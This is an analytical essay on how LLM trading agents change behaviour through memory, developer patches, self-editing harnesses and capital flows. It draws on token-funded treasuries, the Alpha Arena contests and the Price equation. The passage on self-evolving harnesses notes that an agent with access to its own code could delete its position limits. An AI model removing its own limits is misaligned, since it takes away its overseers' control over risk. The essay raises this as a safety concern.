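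Chevalier and Ellison (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that investors move money toward funds with high past returns. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) offer a reason rational investors would do this even though a fund's good returns mostly don't continue. In their model, managers differ in skill, nobody knows a manager's skill in advance, and large funds are harder to run well because their trades move prices. After a good year, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill and add money until the fund is too big to be expected to beat the market. After a bad year, they withdraw money until the fund is small enough that it is no longer expected to lag. These flows keep differences in skill from showing up in future returns.

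Investors also react less as a fund ages. In the model, the weight on the latest year's return when they update their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k + t},$$

where $t$ is the fund's age in years and $k$ measures how sure investors were at the start. With $k = 10$, a return 11 percentage points above the benchmark raises the estimate by 1 point in the first year, but by only 0.55 points in the tenth. An old fund can have a terrible year and keep most of its money without anyone being irrational.

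Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles the first term of the capital equation, because investment returns themselves push a fund away from its best size. In his alternative, investors learn whether managers can identify expected returns from public information, and performance and flows are also linked.

Actual withdrawals are slower than the Berk and Green model implies. Anyone can put money into a successful fund, but only current investors can withdraw from a failing one. Berk and Tonks report that good performers gain much more money than equally bad performers lose. They also find that investors respond less to a fund's returns after two bad years in a row than after one, and that funds with two bad years continue to underperform.

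Berk and Tonks attribute the slowdown in withdrawals after repeated losses to the investors most likely to leave going first. Suppose half of a fund's investors have a 50% chance of leaving after each bad year, and the other half have a 10% chance. After the first bad year 30% of the investors leave, after the second 24% of those who remain, and after the third 19%. The remaining investors are less likely to leave on average, so withdrawals slow even as the evidence against the manager grows. Berk and Tonks suggest that taxes, switching costs and exit charges may keep some investors in the fund.

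The owner of a personal vault is like a fund's only investor. When the owner withdraws, no slower investors are left in the vault, but the decision to stay or withdraw depends on the judgement of one person, who may have seen only a few weeks of trades.

### When the backers hold tokens

Berk and Green's mechanism relies on investors being able to redeem their shares. When they do, the fund pays them out of its assets and shrinks. Berk and Green contrast this with ordinary company securities, where the price adjusts instead. A project's token works like those securities unless the project offers redemption.

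Suppose an agent trades a project's $1 million treasury, and the project's tokens are worth $5 million in total. The agent loses 30% of the treasury, and holders sell until the tokens are worth $1 million. The agent still has $700,000 to trade with, because buyers, not the treasury, paid the sellers. If the project were a mutual fund and investors redeemed half the shares after the loss, the agent would have $350,000.

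In the capital equation, the token sales leave $F$ at zero. They can affect $F$ later if the project planned to raise money by selling more of its own tokens, since each token now brings in less. A project with a large treasury may not need to sell more.

Two other assumptions of the mutual fund model also fail. In the model, success attracts money that makes a fund harder to run. A rising token price doesn't by itself add money to the treasury, so it doesn't limit a successful agent in the same way. The model also assumes that investors learn about skill from the fund's returns. A token holder's return depends on what the next buyer will pay, which can rise while the agent loses money, so a holder who watches only the price may learn little about the agent's trading. Holders could learn more by checking the treasury's on-chain record.

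Token-funded agents have a further advantage on the survival index. A treasury that never pays its token holders reinvests everything, so $\beta = 1$ and $\ln \beta = 0$. An agent with such a treasury would have an index of −0.020 even with the 50:50 agent's poor forecasts, compared with −0.051 for an agent with perfect forecasts whose owner withdraws 5% each round. Over enough rounds, the token-funded agent would end up with nearly all the capital despite its worse forecasts.

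## Where the capital behind failed agents went

In theory, a treasury that never pays anyone can outlast more accurate rivals, but the token-funded agents of late 2024 had few rounds to do so. Most of their tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other, around the end of that year, and then lost nearly all their value. The blockchains recorded who held the tokens and what the treasuries owned, so researchers could estimate how much money people lost and who ended up with it. It is harder to tell whether bad trading contributed to the losses.

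### Eleven treasuries and 925,323 wallets

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* started from about 1,900 AI-tagged projects on CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices, and 182 venture-funded projects from a second database. It kept the 1,035 that work in decentralised finance, exist mainly to invest or give investment advice, and describe themselves as using AI. The study examined ten of these closely, favouring the largest in each type of strategy, and found that only three traded with pooled money.

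The study measured profits in a different group of projects, because many projects have no public wallet. It used eleven projects on Solana with a known treasury address, a traded token and visible trades. Seven ran on ElizaOS, and the others were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. The study left out agents from Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents and their tokens. Buyers there must first acquire a shared token called VIRTUAL, and holding it doesn't show which agent they meant to back.

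At the end of February 2026, the eleven treasuries were $34.3 million ahead in total, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were $191.7 million behind. The tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. SOL, which an investor could have held instead, fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period.

Treasury results varied widely between projects. The treasuries of ai16z, Aiccelerate DAO and Zerebro were ahead, while those of Truth Terminal and several smaller projects were behind. The overall gain also doesn't establish that the agents traded well at their backers' expense, because no one can say how much of it an AI earned. The ledger records that a treasury bought a token, but not whether software or a person decided to buy it, and the study couldn't verify autonomy even for projects with public wallets. ElizaOS's own team told the interviewers that "LLMs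 cannot trade well" without human insight.

### What counts as a profit

The study used each wallet's end-of-day token balance. It counted a rise as a purchase at that day's median price and a fall as a sale, assumed the oldest tokens were sold first, and valued unsold tokens at the latest price.

Suppose a holder buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2, and the price ends at $0.50. The sale counts against the $1 tokens, for a realised gain of $100. The remaining tokens cost $300 and are worth $50, an unrealised loss of $250, so the holder is down $150 overall. Matching the sale to the $3 tokens would change the split between realised and unrealised but not the total, which is sale proceeds plus remaining value minus purchases:

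$$200 + 50 - 400 = -150.$$

A balance can also change without a trade. Someone who moves tokens between two of their own wallets shows up as a seller and a buyer. If both wallets are in the data, the errors cancel in the total, but one wallet can show a large false gain and the other a large false loss.

Newly created tokens are a worse problem because no earlier owner's gain offsets the error. If a founder receives 100 new tokens when the price is $5, the method records a $500 purchase. If the price then falls to $0.50, the method shows a $450 loss, even though the founder may have paid nothing.

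### Winners and losers among the token holders

Aiccelerate DAO accounted for most of the $191.7 million. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets puts the DAO's holders about $166 million behind, although they made up only 1% of the wallets. Holders of the other ten tokens were about $26 million behind in total, and holders of Truth Terminal and Zerebro were ahead.

Under this method, a single Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million. The whole token supply was worth $275 million at its peak, so an ordinary buyer would have needed an enormous position to lose that much. The wallet may instead have received new tokens that the method counted as purchases, or it may have belonged to an exchange. Either way, part of the headline loss would come from the accounting method rather than from trading. The median wallet lost between zero and about $30, depending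 on the project.

Much more money changed hands than the net figure shows. About 259,000 wallets made a profit, and the top 1% of those took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, and given the net figure, the losers must have lost about $2.4 billion. Most of the losers' money thus seems to have gone to other holders, who typically bought early and sold before the fall. The treasuries' $34.3 million would be less than 2% of the losers' losses even if all of it had come from token holders.

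The study is less consistent about the holders' combined peak gain, which it gives as $3.85 billion in one place and $2.4 billion in others, with $2.45 billion for ai16z alone. Much of any such gain existed only on paper, since the price would have collapsed if everyone had tried to sell. The final loss figure is more reliable, at least arithmetically, because the averages for the eleven projects add up to it.

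Two of the study's three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, so they have a professional interest in the industry's reputation. The study presents its results, which are unflattering to the industry, as signs of an immature market rather than an inherently flawed model. A reader may want to discount that interpretation somewhat.

### Why the treasuries peaked late

An agent's treasury can keep growing after its token starts to fall, because token sales take nothing directly out of the treasury. For nearly all of the ten ElizaOS and Virtuals agents whose peaks the study compared, the treasury's value peaked after the token did, often days or weeks later.

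The study suggests that a rising token price drew attention to a project, but new capital reached its treasury only after speculation in the token had peaked. Alternatively, the treasuries may have held other small tokens that peaked later, which would have raised the treasuries' value without any new money. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. In either case, many agents had more to trade with after their backers' tokens began to fall than before.

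Falling token prices could still reduce a treasury's value through its holdings. The ai16z, Big PharmAI and ICM treasuries each had the project's own token among their three largest positions. A treasury with a third of its money in its own token loses 31% of its value when that token falls 93%, even if it makes no trades. Some projects also held other projects' tokens, so a sell-off in one token could shrink another project's treasury. Aiccelerate DAO owned bAInance, and bAInance Labs owned kotopia.

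As one remedy, the study proposes letting holders exchange their tokens for a proportional share of the treasury, as mutual fund investors can. For ai16z, this would have had little effect until the token price had fallen almost to nothing, because holders would have received more by selling to someone else, which takes no money away from the agent. At their respective peaks, the tokens were worth $2.7 billion and the treasury $23 million, so a holder who redeemed would have received less than a cent on the dollar. Even after a 99% fall, the tokens would have been worth $27 million, still more than the treasury at its peak.

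### The end of the ai16z token

The ai16z project launched in October 2024 and presented itself as an investment fund run by AI. Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026) puts the token's highest price at about $2.47, on 2 January 2025. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* dates the peak in the token's total value to a week later. The project renamed itself ElizaOS that month at the demand of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z.

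On 4 August 2026 the founder, Shaw Walters, declared the token completely dead. He said the foundation behind it was dissolving and that holders should expect no buyback or other support. According to Cryptoast, the team had spent its entire remaining treasury and other available funds to settle a class action. Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project couldn't afford to fight it.

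Bad trading is a poor explanation for the price collapse. The treasury was less than 1% of the token's peak value, so losing all of it would have directly caused only a small fraction of holders' losses. The study also found that the ai16z treasury was well ahead on its investments. All the tokens in the study's sample fell by 88% to 99%, whether their treasuries made or lost money.

Doubts about future trading profits may well have contributed to holders' losses. Buyers at a ratio of 118 to 1 were presumably paying for profits they expected the agent to make later, and they could have lost faith in those profits before the agent lost any money. But Truth Terminal's holders were $24.1 million ahead while its treasury had lost money, which is hard to explain if holders' fortunes depended mainly on the trading record.

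It is less clear what happened to the treasury's gains. By 30 November 2025, ai16z's treasury held about $139,000, or 0.6% of its peak. Three months later, the study's calculation still showed a large profit. Both can be true, because the calculation treats assets that leave a wallet as sold at that day's price. If a treasury's $10 million of tokens doubled in value and it then sent them all to another wallet, the calculation would show a $10 million gain even though the treasury was empty. If the two ai16z figures cover the same assets, most of the gain had left the wallet. The project could have spent the money, moved it to other wallets or swapped it for assets the study didn't track.

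The lawsuit was also about alleged misrepresentation rather than losing trades. The law firm Burwick Law filed it in April 2026 against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and several affiliates, alleging false advertising, deceptive practices, negligent misstatements and unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs alleged that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had marketed as autonomous. If that's true, people complained because humans were making the decisions, not because an AI made them badly. A settlement doesn't establish whether the allegation is true.

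The complaint also alleged that holders lost out when the project replaced its old token with a new one. The supply rose from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens, with 40% going to insiders. The tenfold increase alone would harm nobody if every holder got ten new tokens for each old one, but giving insiders an extra 40% of the new supply would leave previous holders with at most 60%. Someone who had owned 1% of the tokens would then own no more than 0.6%. That dilution is a serious grievance, but it explains only a small part of a fall of around 90%.

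Unlike the token sales, the settlement took money out of the project. It came roughly nineteen months after the peak, in a court case over how the project had described itself. Cryptoast doesn't report how much of the money will reach token holders.

Walters says he owns the intellectual property and will keep developing ElizaOS as open-source software without a token. The foundation's closure doesn't stop the agents that operators run on their own servers or change how they trade.

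### Equal stakes in Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a live trading contest run by the AI research company Nof1, had no token or outside backers. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of Nof1's money in perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same prompt template and market data every two to three minutes. They could see their open positions and total return but not their earlier decisions, and Nof1 acknowledged that this would limit their ability to learn from mistakes.

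Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* list the same two winners but give different balances for the other four models. ForkLog's figures come from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and may have been recorded at a different time.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Final balance, from ForkLog |
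|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

By either count, the six accounts lost between 28% and 30% of their combined money. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its loss by Protos' figures. Fees don't explain the ranking, since Qwen paid more, $1,654, and still won.

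The order could easily have been different. According to Protos, Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October. An investor who gave DeepSeek money that day because of its record, and left it there, would have lost about half within a week or so.

Nof1 then ran four parallel contests with eight models, giving each model $10,000 per contest. One contest had no extra conditions, one required strict stop-losses, one let models see their rivals' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. The models now traded US technology stocks, so the results don't continue those of the crypto season. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) adds that they traded synthetic tokens that follow share prices rather than the shares themselves.

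According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts lost about a third of their money overall. SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, attributes the 32 results to both seasons, but eight models in four contests already make 32. The results are also not independent, since they all come from the same two weeks.

Grok 4.20 had the best single result, gaining 34.59% in the contest where models could see the standings. It gained 12.11% over all four contests. It placed 158 trades in the contest it won, while a Qwen model given the same prompt placed 1,418. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the whole crypto season, so its trading frequency evidently wasn't fixed.

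Equal starting stakes are sensible for comparing models. A model that had a bad fortnight in crypto gets a fair test in stocks, and nobody has to work out how much of its later result came from having less money. But they also undo whatever selection the first season had produced. In the capital equation, restarting an account at $10,000 means a flow of

$$F = 10{,}000 - W_{\text{end}},$$

where $W_{\text{end}}$ is the final balance. With Protos' figures, that would mean adding $6,267 to GPT-5's account and taking $2,232 from Qwen's. If each model had kept its own balance instead, Qwen would have entered the next contest with 3.3 times as much money as GPT-5 and 28% of the total, up from 17%.

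Alpha Arena can't show what happens when capital is reallocated based on results, because its organiser replaced the money that losing agents had lost. Seventeen days of trading would have been a poor basis for reallocating it anyway, as DeepSeek's reversal suggests.

In May 2026, after most of the models had lost money, SUI Group and the hedge fund Karatage led a $15 million investment in Nof1, more than a hundred times what the models had lost across both seasons. SUI Group, which put in $3 million, said the experiments supported Nof1's view that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. An investor announcing its own deal has a strong incentive to present the losses that way. But the money was meant to pay for better agents, so the losses helped Nof1 raise capital, whereas the selection argument predicts that losses drive capital away.

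Nof1 plans to develop its own models for a second season and give them web search and more time to reason. Sina reports that the second season had not started.

### Do owners withdraw after a loss?

Neither case shows whether people withdraw their deposits from an agent because it traded badly, so on this evidence the claim that they do is an assumption. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* measures holders' profits and losses, not deposits and withdrawals, and Alpha Arena had no outside depositors.

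The agents whose users can most easily withdraw are also the hardest to study. Giza had about 30,000 agents and $6.9 million in November 2025, or roughly $230 per agent. Its activity is spread across users' private wallets, with no common treasury. The study rated all four projects of this kind as having low observability.

The public record may also omit the agents that capital moves to. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when AI trading strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Successful operators have little reason to advertise. If Izydorczyk is right, researchers will know much more about the agents that lose money than about the ones that replace them.

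To find out where the capital went, a researcher would need every deposit and withdrawal for many separately owned agents, along with each agent's earlier returns. They could then compare owners whose agents did badly with owners whose agents did better over the same days. Without that comparison, a general withdrawal from crypto would look like a response to poor trading, because prices, balances and confidence all fall together.

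DX Terminal Pro is a promising place to try this, since each owner had a separate vault on a public ledger. But its withdrawal limit would complicate the result, because an owner who wanted to leave after a loss might first have had to get the agent to sell its tokens and pay the fee.

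## Which channel changes trading behaviour most

Memory, patches and capital are hard to compare because researchers measure their effects in different ways. Studies of memory usually report returns, DXRG's repairs changed error rates, and the work on treasuries counted who lost money. One possible common measure, based on the competition argument, is the capital-weighted rate of dominated trades. This is the share of each agent's decisions that are dominated trades, averaged across agents and weighted by capital, so that an agent with $10,000 counts ten times as much as one with $1,000. By this measure, the channel that changes trading behaviour most is the one that contributes most to the change in that average.

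An agent can lower its rate just by trading less. The measure also doesn't capture bad forecasts, since a trade that might have paid off isn't dominated.

### Separating capital shifts from changes within agents

The Price equation splits the change in such an average into two parts. George Price derived it to describe how natural selection changes a trait in a population, but it applies to any weighted average. Let $z_i$ be agent $i$'s rate of dominated trades and $w_i$ the factor by which its capital grows or shrinks. Then

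$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

where the averages and the covariance weight each agent by its starting capital. The first term is negative when agents that make more dominated trades lose capital relative to the others. The second adds up the changes within agents, weighted by the capital each agent has afterwards.

Take two invented agents with 50 units of capital each. Agent A makes dominated trades in 10% of its decisions and agent B in 30%, so the average is 20%. Some time later, A has 55 units and a rate of 8%, while B has 35 units and a rate of 15%. The new average is

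$$\frac{55 \times 8 + 35 \times 15}{90} \approx 10.7\%.$$

If capital had moved but neither agent had changed, the average would have been $(55 \times 10 + 35 \times 30)/90 \approx 17.8\%$. The shift of capital therefore accounts for about 2.2 points of the fall, and changes within the agents account for the other 7.1.

The capital term combines trading results with deposits and withdrawals. If A earned its 5 extra units by trading, and B lost 5 by trading and had 10 withdrawn, trading results and the withdrawal each contribute about 1.1 points.

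Dividing the second term between memory and patches is harder, because each can change how well the other works. Suppose B's rate would be 30% with neither, 24% with memory alone, 18% with a patch alone and 15% with both, and that A's small improvement came entirely from memory. Crediting B's patch first attributes 4.7 points of the overall fall to patches and 2.4 to memory. Reversing the order attributes 3.5 to patches and 3.6 to memory, which puts memory slightly ahead. Averaging the two orders gives 4.1 for patches and 3.0 for memory, but that is a convention and doesn't show which channel caused the overlap.

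In a real fleet, the second term would also include changes that are neither memory nor patches, because owners rewrite their instructions and move their sliders.

Memory's share is the easiest to isolate by experiment. *ACE-Trader* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) runs the whole trading workflow twice at every step, once with memory and once without, starting from the same account and market data. It uses the difference in returns after costs to train small networks that choose which memories to retrieve, while the language model stays fixed. This comparison measures what memory contributes to a single decision, but not the effects that build up as two accounts diverge over weeks. It also measures returns rather than dominated trades.

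New agents also change the average, by $\phi(\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z_{\text{old}})$, where $\phi$ is the fraction of all capital they hold afterwards, $\bar z_{\text{new}}$ is their average, and $\bar z_{\text{old}}$ is the updated average for the existing agents. If agent C launches with 10 units and runs an old copy of B's software with its original 30% rate, the overall average rises from 10.7% to about 12.7%, which cancels nearly all of the improvement from moving capital. New launches can have this effect in every period.

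### How the channels differ

| | Memory | Patches | Movement of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next decision | Often days or weeks to write, and longer to install | Immediate for trading losses, but withdrawals wait for a backer |
| Reach | Usually one agent | Every agent that installs the patch | The balance of each agent that loses or gains money |
| Persistence | Until the lesson drops out of the prompt | Until a rewrite removes it | Until new money arrives |
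| Loss that triggers it | Any loss the agent records, including bad luck | Mostly losses with a recognisable fault | Any loss that nobody reimburses, plus whatever worries backers |
| Cost of a wrong inference | One agent follows a bad rule | Every updated agent makes the same mistake | A sound agent shrinks, or a poor one grows |

When a thief drains an agent's wallet, a developer's patch tends to change trading behaviour most. Sending money to a thief for nothing is clearly a dominated trade, and developers can usually trace the fault. Suppose a flaw exposes 100 equally funded agents, and a thief empties one of them before the developers publish a fix. The theft removes one flawed agent from the average, while the fix can protect the other 99. A lesson in the victim's memory does little good, because the victim has nothing left to trade and the other agents normally can't read its memory.

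Slow losses to fees also favour patches, if somebody looks for them. *MemTrial* (2026) compares language-model agents with a portfolio split equally among the available assets. On one benchmark, InvestorBench, most of the agents earned 10.7 to 11.7 basis points a day before costs, close to the equal split's 11.4 (a basis point is 0.01%). But they paid 1.0 to 2.5 basis points a day in trading costs, compared with 0.1 for the equal split.

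A drain like this shifts capital extremely slowly. An extra cost of 2 basis points a day is as small as the edge in the earlier 51% bet, so a 99:1 gap would take roughly 90 years of trading days to open. The cost is also hard to detect in a memory that scores one trade at a time, because daily price moves are so much larger. But a developer can add up the fees on the first day.

MemTrial's own system, which learns when to trust its memory, paid only 0.2 basis points a day in trading costs. Better use of memory can evidently go along with low costs, though here developers had to build the mechanism. Removing the fees wouldn't have fixed everything, since agents on a second benchmark, PortBench, still trailed the equal split with trading costs set to zero.

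A failed strategy is much harder to correct through any channel. The agents in DXAP, DXRG's later fleet, tended to chase price moves. Barton and colleagues found that the agents opened positions after a move of more than 0.75% in an hour about 2.5 times as often as such moves occurred, with no detectable gain over the next four hours. These trades weren't dominated, because chasing might have made money, so the rate of dominated trades could stay the same even if every agent stopped chasing.

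Memory can produce a rule against chasing within a day, but that rule is costly when prices keep rising. Prompt edits may not help much with choosing assets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) finds that prompt rules changed how much of their money its agents invested but had little effect on which stocks they chose. As for capital, Barton and colleagues compared DXAP's agents by strategy style, prompt template and user group, and found no group that was reliably profitable. An owner could save money by withdrawing it from the fleet, but had no clearly better group of agents to move it to. If every owner withdraws the same fraction, the capital-weighted average doesn't change.

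### Patches have the strongest evidence

On current evidence, patches change trading behaviour more than memory or capital does, provided developers can identify the error and operators install the fix. DXRG's prompt edits cut the share of sell decisions that cited invented rules from 57% to 3%, and no study of either other channel reports a comparable change in a specific trading error.

DXAP provides further evidence that the harness influences trading. Its prompts listed the three contracts that had risen most, and agents chose the third-ranked contract about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth. Barton and colleagues call this the one clean causal result in their record. Lengthening the list would probably change what the agents bought, even with the same model and instructions.

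The same fleet responded much less to its own losses. Each step up on the owner's risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage (the ratio of a position's size to the money backing it), while recent profit or loss had no comparable effect on position size. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

Memory seems mainly to affect how much risk an individual agent takes. In the LiveMACE trial, all five models had smaller tail losses with memory. Capital determines which projects can continue, but it is only loosely related to how well their agents trade. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, token holders lost money while the treasuries gained, and the study describes the link between what agents did and what holders earned as weak.

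This ranking deserves only moderate confidence. DXRG chose which faults to repair and measured each repair by the fault it was meant to remove, a much easier test than improving returns in a noisy market. It also made the repairs before launch, so they weren't responses to real losses. None of the studies measured dominated trades directly. An agent may cite a false rule and still make a good trade, and refusing to trade because of fees involves no trade, so neither fault shows that an agent made a dominated trade.

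No known study measures all three channels in the same agents. Barton and colleagues come closest with DXAP, but they analyse memory, prompts and returns separately. They report that DX Terminal Pro users withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, but don't compare withdrawals between owners whose agents did well and those whose agents did badly. A study of all three channels would need data on those withdrawals and a log of every change to memory and software. Xia and colleagues already ask researchers to report what parts of an agent can change, what triggers an update and how much history it uses.

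### When nobody maintains the software

Abandoned software gets no patches, so only memory and capital can reduce its mistakes. In the example with agents A and B, if B gets no patch but everything else stays the same, including the movement of capital, B's rate falls only to 24% and the average falls to 14.2%. Memory accounts for 3.6 points of the fall in the average and capital for 2.2. If memory were removed too, capital would have the largest effect, still 2.2 points, because no other channel would be left.

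Developers who copy an abandoned design also copy its omissions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined seven trading-agent codebases and found that none enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

### Agents that edit their own harness

Some agents can rewrite their own harness without waiting for a developer. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second call to the language model to review the agent's recent trades, reasons and returns, then rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions for gathering evidence and sizing positions. The model's weights stay fixed. An agent can make such an edit almost as quickly as it can store a memory, but the edit applies to every later decision, while a memory applies only when the agent retrieves it.

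Kim and colleagues tested this on 15 large US stocks in six simulated one-month periods, rewriting the prompt every five trading days. The table compares the self-editing agent with one that had the same tools and a fixed prompt. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Period | Model | Fixed prompt | Self-edited prompt | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-5-mini | +3.30% | +5.10% | +4.11% |
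| April 2025 | GPT-5-mini | −4.71% | −6.60% | −2.48% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-mini | +4.86% | +6.84% | +5.79% |
| November 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | −2.24% | −1.07% | +0.09% |
| February 2026 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | +2.29% | +2.92% | +0.23% |
| April 2026 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | +4.73% | +3.69% | +9.23% |

Self-editing helped in four periods and hurt in two, one with a sharp drop and partial recovery and the other with a strong rally. More than half of the self-editing agent's January advantage over the fixed agent came from a single day, when the chipmaker Nvidia's stock fell 17%. The self-editing agent held 2.9% of its portfolio in Nvidia, compared with 10.7% for the fixed agent. A sizing rule that the agent had written for itself contributed to the smaller holding, but one lucky day is weak evidence for self-editing.

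Editing the prompt more often lowered returns. Over the three GPT-5-mini periods, average returns were 0.16% with daily edits, 0.97% with edits every three days, and 1.78% with edits every five days. The fixed prompt averaged 1.15% over the same periods, so daily editing did worse than no editing. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent editing daily reacts to noise.

One safeguard is to test each edit before adopting it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalises this as a loop in which the model stays fixed and the agent proposes changes to its harness. The system adopts a change only after validation gives enough evidence that it raises the expected reward. This can work well outside trading. In *Self-Harness* (2026), edits that passed validation raised GLM-5's score on one benchmark from 46.1% to 57.0%.

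A trading agent has no equally quick test. The invented agent from the first section would need about 3,200 independent trades with each of two versions of its harness to detect a 0.2% difference between them. Backtests are faster, and *MadEvolve* (2026) uses them when it has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite parts of a trading strategy, with a record of all earlier attempts in the prompt. But an agent that tries 100 worthless edits and keeps any that beat the old version by two standard errors will keep about two by luck.

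Self-modification can also make weak models perform worse. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a coding experiment in which GPT-5-Nano's performance fell by 68.2% when it tried to modify its own tools, while a stronger model did well with the same method.

The danger grows with how much the agent can edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) gives an agent access to all of its own source code, including its tools and execution control. A trading agent with that access could delete its own position limits, so those limits should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

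If self-editing becomes reliable, the distinction between memory and patches will matter less, because the same loss could lead to both a stored lesson and a software change within an hour. Results so far are too mixed to rank self-editing above repairs by developers.

### Retraining on trade records

Retraining changes the model's weights, so what it teaches survives when someone erases the agent's memory and reaches every agent that switches to the new model. Bad lessons are also harder to remove from the weights than from a memory store, where a developer can delete them individually.

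*Design and Empirical Study of a Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Investment System* (2026) describes several attempts to train models for trading. Trading-R1 trains a model on examples of financial reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, on increasingly difficult tasks. FLAG-Trader also uses reinforcement learning for trading decisions, and TradingGroup turns its agents' own trading into labelled training examples.

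DXRG has tried retraining on records from its own harness. Barton and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 41,203 agent turns, and its score on DXRG's internal trading test improved from 119 to 96, where lower is better. They describe the result as early and not externally validated, and they claim no trading advantage from it. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal when they come from a fleet that was losing money.

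Retraining and patches may also overlap. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) alternates between editing an agent's harness and training its model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a separate work, leaves open whether the two reinforce each other or only add separate gains, and recommends comparing old and new combinations under matched conditions. Trading researchers would need the same comparison before crediting an improvement to the new weights.

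### If capital followed audited returns

Capital could have a larger effect than the other channels if backers knew which agents traded well. In the example, moving all of B's money to A at the start would have cut the average from 20% to 10%, slightly more than all the channels achieved together. Moving capital couldn't have cut it further, because the average can't fall below the best existing agent's rate unless an agent itself changes.

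*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes Recall, a project that tries to direct support to agents that perform well. Users stake tokens on agents they expect to do well, and the project ranks the agents in contests by risk-adjusted measures such as the Calmar ratio, which divides annual return by the largest fall from a peak. The paper calls the system "an ungameable meritocracy", but that is a strong claim for any ranking that people can profit from influencing. A stake changes the capital-weighted average only if it gives the agent more money to trade.

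Auditing can confirm that a return is real without showing that the agent earned it through skill. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separated the returns of ten agents trading Chinese shares into gains from the market, broad investment styles, and stock selection. Nine of the ten lost money on stock selection, including three of the four with the highest total returns. A backer who chose an agent by total return would probably have paid for market exposure that an index fund could provide.

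Past returns predicted little in DXAP either. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.018, indistinguishable from zero. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* advises backers to ask for an agent's alpha, the part of its return that market exposure doesn't explain, and warns that even a year of data from a single run wouldn't be enough to distinguish most models.

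Reacting faster to returns wouldn't solve this. Agent4Crypto shifts influence among its three internal traders, much as a backer might shift money among agents. Gan and colleagues compared the system, which uses longer-term feedback, with a version that followed the latest market direction. The system with longer-term feedback kept a more defensive mix through a fall in Bitcoin.

Backers might learn more from an audit of avoidable costs. Without waiting a year to judge an agent's forecasts, an auditor could use its logs to count how often it sold a token and immediately bought it back, or paid fees to reverse its own trades.

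## What each channel does to the argument for coherence

An agent can stop taking guaranteed losses without having consistent preferences, but the competition argument requires them. Each channel can reduce the losses of the circular agent from the first section, which prefers token A to B, B to C and C to A. The increase in coherence, however, may be in the model, the model with its memory, the whole agent, or the market.

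### A note against completing the cycle

Suppose the agent has swapped token A for C, C for B and B for A, then stored the lesson "do not buy back a token you have just sold". The next time it holds B, the lesson is in the model's prompt, so the agent does not swap B for A and saves a fee.

An ordinary memory loop might never produce that lesson. Each swap gave the agent a token it preferred, and a 2.3% fee is small compared with a memecoin's daily price moves. The mistake is visible only across all three trades, but Agent4Crypto, for example, judges one decision at a time. A lesson that names the three tokens would also be too narrow, because the twelve tokens in DX Terminal Pro make 220 sets of three and Agent4Crypto puts only three lessons into a prompt.

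When the lesson works, the model becomes more coherent only while it has its memory. The agent may still prefer A to B but hold back, or the note may have changed its preference. Both descriptions fit the same trades while the note stays in the prompt, and both predict that the agent will start cycling again if someone erases the note.

An agent can escape a money pump by sticking to an earlier plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues against this escape using Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that this principle amounts to assuming agents have no memory.

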